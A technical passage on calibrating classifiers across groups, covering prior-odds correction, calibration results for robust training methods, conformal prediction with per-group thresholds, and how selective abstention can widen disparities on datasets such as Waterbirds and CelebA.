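The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds of a class are the evidence from the input times the class's odds before anyone sees the input, and balancing changes only the second factor. If $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the weighted share of the class in training and $\pi_{\text{use}}$ its share in use, then

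$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})} .$$

A probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1. The class's prior odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the corrected odds are 4/9, a probability of 0.31. To keep the same decisions, a developer must also lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10.

The formula assumes that the model is calibrated on the balanced data, that the class's share of examples in use is known, and that examples within each class have the same distribution in training and in use. If the share were 20% instead of 10%, the corrected probability would be 0.50. The third assumption fails when training balances groups instead of classes, because balancing groups also changes the mix of backgrounds within each class.

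Suppose a Waterbirds model trained on four equal groups gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.80, and it is used on photographs with the original training proportions. Correcting for the class shares alone gives 0.55. Correcting within each background gives 0.06 on land, where waterbirds are rare, and 0.96 on water. The within-background probabilities are right for that mix, but they make predictions depend on the background again. A developer who expects the link between bird and background to change should correct only for the class shares.

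Group DRO has no fixed $\pi_{\text{train}}$ because its weights change throughout training, so the shift in the log-odds has to be estimated from held-out data.

CVaR training also lowers confidence on ambiguous photographs. If the whole dataset were like the earlier example, where 70% of similar-looking photographs showed waterbirds, ERM would give "waterbird" a probability of 0.70. With a tail fraction of $\alpha=0.8$, the worst 80% of examples contains all the landbirds but only 50 of every 70 waterbirds, so the best probability is 50/80, or 0.63. For any $\alpha$ of 0.6 or less, it is 0.50. A small tail fraction can therefore make the predicted probabilities for ambiguous examples nearly uninformative.

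### Measured effects on calibration

Yang and colleagues report ECE for every method in SubpopBench, but only for whole test sets. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for models trained with group labels. They selected these models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the figures describe best cases for worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CheXpert |
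|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.9 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Group DRO | 9.1 | 8.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 21.1 |
| CVaR | 8.2 | 2.6 | 32.9 | 41.4 | 40.4 |
| Group resampling | 8.0 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 20.1 |
| DFR | 7.1 | 8.9 | 16.6 | 8.8 | 39.5 |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on all five datasets, but lower ECE only on Waterbirds. The difference probably comes from the test sets. The Waterbirds test set has balanced backgrounds, so ERM's reliance on the background makes it overconfident there. The CheXpert test set is a random sample of the same data as the training set, so balancing moves the predicted probabilities away from the test frequencies. The odds correction should recover some of the lost calibration.

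CVaR's calibration errors on MultiNLI and CivilComments are close to those of a model that gives all labels nearly the same probability. On MultiNLI, for example, the accuracy was 75.1%, which is 41.8 points above the 33.3% confidence of a model that gives three labels equal probability. The search covered tail fractions from 0.01 to 1, so CVaR's good calibration on Waterbirds and CelebA may come from larger fractions.

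Yang and colleagues describe a negative correlation between ECE and worst-group accuracy as a trade-off, although a negative correlation would mean that the two improve together, since a lower ECE is better. The table does not support either reading as a general rule. Their stopping experiment gives a clearer result. Stopping at the lowest overall ECE lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on average over the 12 datasets, the largest loss among 14 stopping rules.

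Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, measured calibration by group. They predicted outcomes such as death in hospital from three databases of patient records, the largest covering 212,140 patients. They defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. Each group includes patients with and without the predicted outcome, so the study tests differences between populations rather than reliance on a known shortcut.

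In the largest database, the ordinary model for predicting death in hospital had a calibration error of 0.27 percentage points overall but 0.65 for Black patients, about a third of their 2% death rate. Sampling the racial and ethnic groups equally lowered the error for Black patients by 0.35 points. Group DRO and its variants reduced calibration error only for patients aged 75 to 90, by 0.37 points. When the groups were defined by age, these methods also made calibration worse for younger patients.

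Differences in death rates probably explain part of this. A model that predicted only each age group's average death rate would have a loss of 0.17 for patients aged 75 to 90 and 0.04 for those aged 30 to 45. Plain group DRO therefore concentrates on older patients even if the model's predictions for them are already as good as they can be. A variant that subtracts this baseline loss did the least harm to younger patients. Across the five prediction tasks, other methods rarely beat ERM on all the data, and Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data or less noisy data instead.

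Neither comparison includes KL or Wasserstein training. Hanselle and colleagues found lower ECE with KL weights, but this was a pooled result on corrupted images, so it is weak evidence about calibration within groups. A developer who uses either kind of set has to measure its effect on group calibration directly.

### Prediction sets with one shared threshold

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single label with a set of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any trained classifier:

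1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ seems implausible for input $x$, such as 1 minus the model's probability for $y$.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of $n$ held-out examples, called the calibration set.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take number $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

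With 99 calibration examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If new examples come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the returned set of labels contains the true label at least 90% of the time on average. The rate at which the set contains the true label is called *coverage*. In Waterbirds, this set can contain one label, both labels or none.

The guarantee applies to the whole population, not to each group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, measured the difference between overall and per-group coverage on Waterbirds and CelebA. They trained final layers on features from four pretrained image networks, using ERM, DFR, AFR, group subsampling and group DRO. They resampled the calibration and test images so that the label and attribute matched 95% of the time. On Waterbirds with features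 from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, ERM's prediction sets contained the true label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land.

The size of such a shortfall has a simple formula. Let $\pi$ be the worst group's share of the calibration data, and let $F_{\text{worst}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{rest}}(t)$ be the shares of the worst group and of all other examples whose true labels score at most $t$. With continuous scores and plenty of data, the shared threshold satisfies $\pi F_{\text{worst}}(\hat q)+(1-\pi)F_{\text{rest}}(\hat q)=0.9$. Rearranging gives

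$$0.9-F_{\text{worst}}(\hat q)=(1-\pi)\bigl[F_{\text{rest}}(\hat q)-F_{\text{worst}}(\hat q)\bigr]\le(1-\pi)\,D_{\text{KS}},$$

where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance $D_{\text{KS}}$ is the largest gap between the two functions at any threshold. Waterbirds on land had $\pi=0.025$, so they had almost no influence on the threshold. The bound held in all eight combinations of network and dataset. The actual shortfall was 59–93% of the bound on Waterbirds and 43–58% on CelebA.

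### A separate threshold for each group

The remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration examples. The method needs to know a new photograph's background but not its true label, because it tests each possible label in turn. On a land photograph, it compares the score of "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the score of "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land.

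The table shows worst-group coverage for ERM under both rules, and how far it varied across training methods. The target is 90%.

| Dataset and features | ERM, shared threshold | ERM, group thresholds | Range across methods, shared | Range across methods, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 points | 2.4 points |
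| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 21.7 points | 0.7 points |
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 82.1% | 88.0% | 7.1 points | 0.3 points |
| CelebA, CLIP | 82.2% | 88.6% | 5.9 points | 0.3 points |

Group thresholds raised ERM's worst-group coverage by up to 34.5 points without retraining. The ranges in the last column are small largely because each group's threshold targets 90% coverage. Worst-group coverage still falls below 90%, mostly because it is the lowest of four noisy results. In a simulation, an exactly valid procedure reached worst-group coverage of 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, close to the observed averages of 86.6% and 88.0%.

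Octadion and colleagues also trained the whole ResNet50 on Waterbirds. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% under ERM to 73.8%. With a shared threshold, it also raised worst-group coverage from 56.8% to 73.3%. With a separate threshold for each group, coverage was 86.5% for ERM and 86.1% for group DRO.

Robust training can still make the sets more informative. With CLIP features on Waterbirds, group thresholds enlarged ERM's average set for the worst group from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, so at least 28% of these photographs got both labels. The best robust method's sets averaged only 1.16 labels. Robust training gave smaller sets than ERM in five of the six combinations that could be compared, though the evidence is too weak to rank the methods.

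The study is limited to binary tasks, and most of its experiments use frozen features. The ResNet50 baselines are also weak. DFR reached 81.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with a published 92.9%. The analysis excludes 33 of 200 runs for low worst-group accuracy, but restoring the excluded methods raised the largest range under group thresholds only from 2.4 to 2.7 points.

The CelebA resampling is a bigger concern. It made blond men 47.5% of the data by drawing 7,095 calibration examples from about 140 different photographs. The CelebA results are therefore weak evidence of how the method works when blond men are rare.

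### Abstaining on uncertain cases

A model can also use its confidence to abstain on uncertain cases and pass them to a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets with spurious correlations. As ERM models abstained more often, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on every dataset, but worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases, while accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The results for Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays were mixed.

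In the X-ray task, the model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so the model could learn to detect the tube instead. Its worst group was patients with fluid but no tube or other device, who may still need a diagnosis. If the model were confidently wrong about one of these patients, the case would not go to the person who reviews uncertain cases.

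Abstention can lower a group's accuracy if the model is confidently wrong on that group. Signed confidence is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, so abstaining below a confidence threshold $\tau$ removes the examples with signed confidence between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Suppose signed confidence is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with a mean of 1.5 in the majority and −0.25 in the minority.

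| Group | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy with $\tau=1$ | Share of cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Minority | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues prove that for normal and many other symmetric distributions, abstaining steadily raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below.

A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still fall further behind as the confidence threshold rises. Jones and colleagues compared models with a reference that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but picks them at random, regardless of group. To match this reference at every threshold, the worst group must have many cases near zero confidence. If its error rate is 40% and the error rate elsewhere is 5%, the density of such cases must be at least eight times as high as elsewhere. ERM models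 did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group.

With group DRO, worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the models abstained more, at a rate close to the reference, with small gaps remaining on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Signed confidences also became much more similar across groups, although group DRO doesn't directly optimise for this. Robust training therefore matters more for abstention than for coverage. Setting a separate confidence threshold for each group can equalise abstention rates, but it can't help a group in which confident answers are more likely to be wrong.

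### Repairing a trained model

The repair needs labelled examples with known attributes that played no part in training, fitting the last layer or tuning. The steps depend on whether the application uses probabilities or prediction sets:

1. Measure average confidence minus accuracy for each attribute value, and coverage for each combination of label and attribute.
2. If training balanced the classes, apply the odds correction with the class shares expected in use.
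3. For probabilities, fit a separate temperature for each attribute value by minimising the average cross-entropy on its examples.
4. For prediction sets, compute a threshold for each combination of label and attribute.
5. Repeat the measurements on examples that none of these steps used.

The odds correction comes before the temperature because it adds a constant to the log-odds, which a temperature can only rescale. Fitting a separate constant for each background would make the model favour landbirds on land backgrounds. A temperature can't introduce this bias, but its fitted value still depends on the mix of birds in the held-out calibration data. That data should therefore have the mix expected in use, with weighting if necessary.

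Group thresholds don't depend on the proportions of the groups. When Octadion and colleagues changed the share of matching backgrounds from 95% to 50%, worst-group coverage moved by at most 2.4 percentage points. The evidence for group thresholds is stronger than the evidence for group temperatures, whose benefit has to be checked on held-out data.

A 90% threshold needs at least nine examples in a group, because with fewer the rule has to return every label, and in practice it needs far more. With 66 examples, the smallest number of draws per group in the Waterbirds experiments, the true coverage varies by about 3.5 points from one calibration set to another. With 250, the variation is about 1.9 points. For temperatures, 400 examples per attribute value give a standard error of about 2 points for the gap between confidence and accuracy when accuracy is 80%.

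Group thresholds can do harm when the groups are small and the shared threshold is nearly right. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted answers on a five-point scale about the impact of AI for 12 groups defined by race and education, each with 32 to 355 calibration cases. For their strongest predictor, group thresholds widened the average coverage gap between the best and worst covered groups from 13.5 to 14.7 points and slightly enlarged the prediction sets. Much of both gaps is probably noise from small test groups, since the gap with the shared threshold was only 5.6 points when each group's coverage was averaged over 100 data splits before the groups were compared.

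Their alternative moves each group's threshold towards the shared one:

$$\hat q_g^{\,\text{new}}=\frac{n_g}{n_g+50}\,\hat q_g+\frac{50}{n_g+50}\,\hat q .$$

A group with 50 calibration examples ends up halfway between the two. Shrinking the thresholds this way brought the gap back to 13.3 points but gives up the guarantee within each group. For a shortfall of 39 points, as on Waterbirds with CLIP, the plain group threshold is the better choice even with 66 examples. For a shortfall of a few points, the developer should shrink the thresholds or collect more examples first.

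If the attribute is unknown when the model is in use, a small classifier can predict it from the network's features. The developer should then group the calibration examples by predicted attributes too, so that both stages make the same kinds of mistake. Octadion and colleagues tried this in 34 combinations of training method, network and dataset. Worst-group coverage stayed within 2 points of the result with true groups in 30 of them when the score was based on cumulative probabilities, but in only 25 when it was simply 1 minus the label's probability.

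The largest loss of coverage was 5.1 points, for ERM with CLIP features on Waterbirds. Mistaking a minority photograph for a majority one is the error that lowers coverage, because the majority's threshold is usually stricter. High accuracy in predicting the attribute did not rule out such losses, so coverage still has to be checked on some examples whose true groups are known.

Predicting an attribute such as gender for individual people also raises legal and ethical problems. Octadion and colleagues recommend it only where the operator already holds the attribute lawfully or where the prediction stays inside an internal audit. The operator can avoid the prediction by applying, for each label, the highest of its group thresholds to every photograph. Every group then gets at least the coverage its own threshold would give, but more photographs get both labels.
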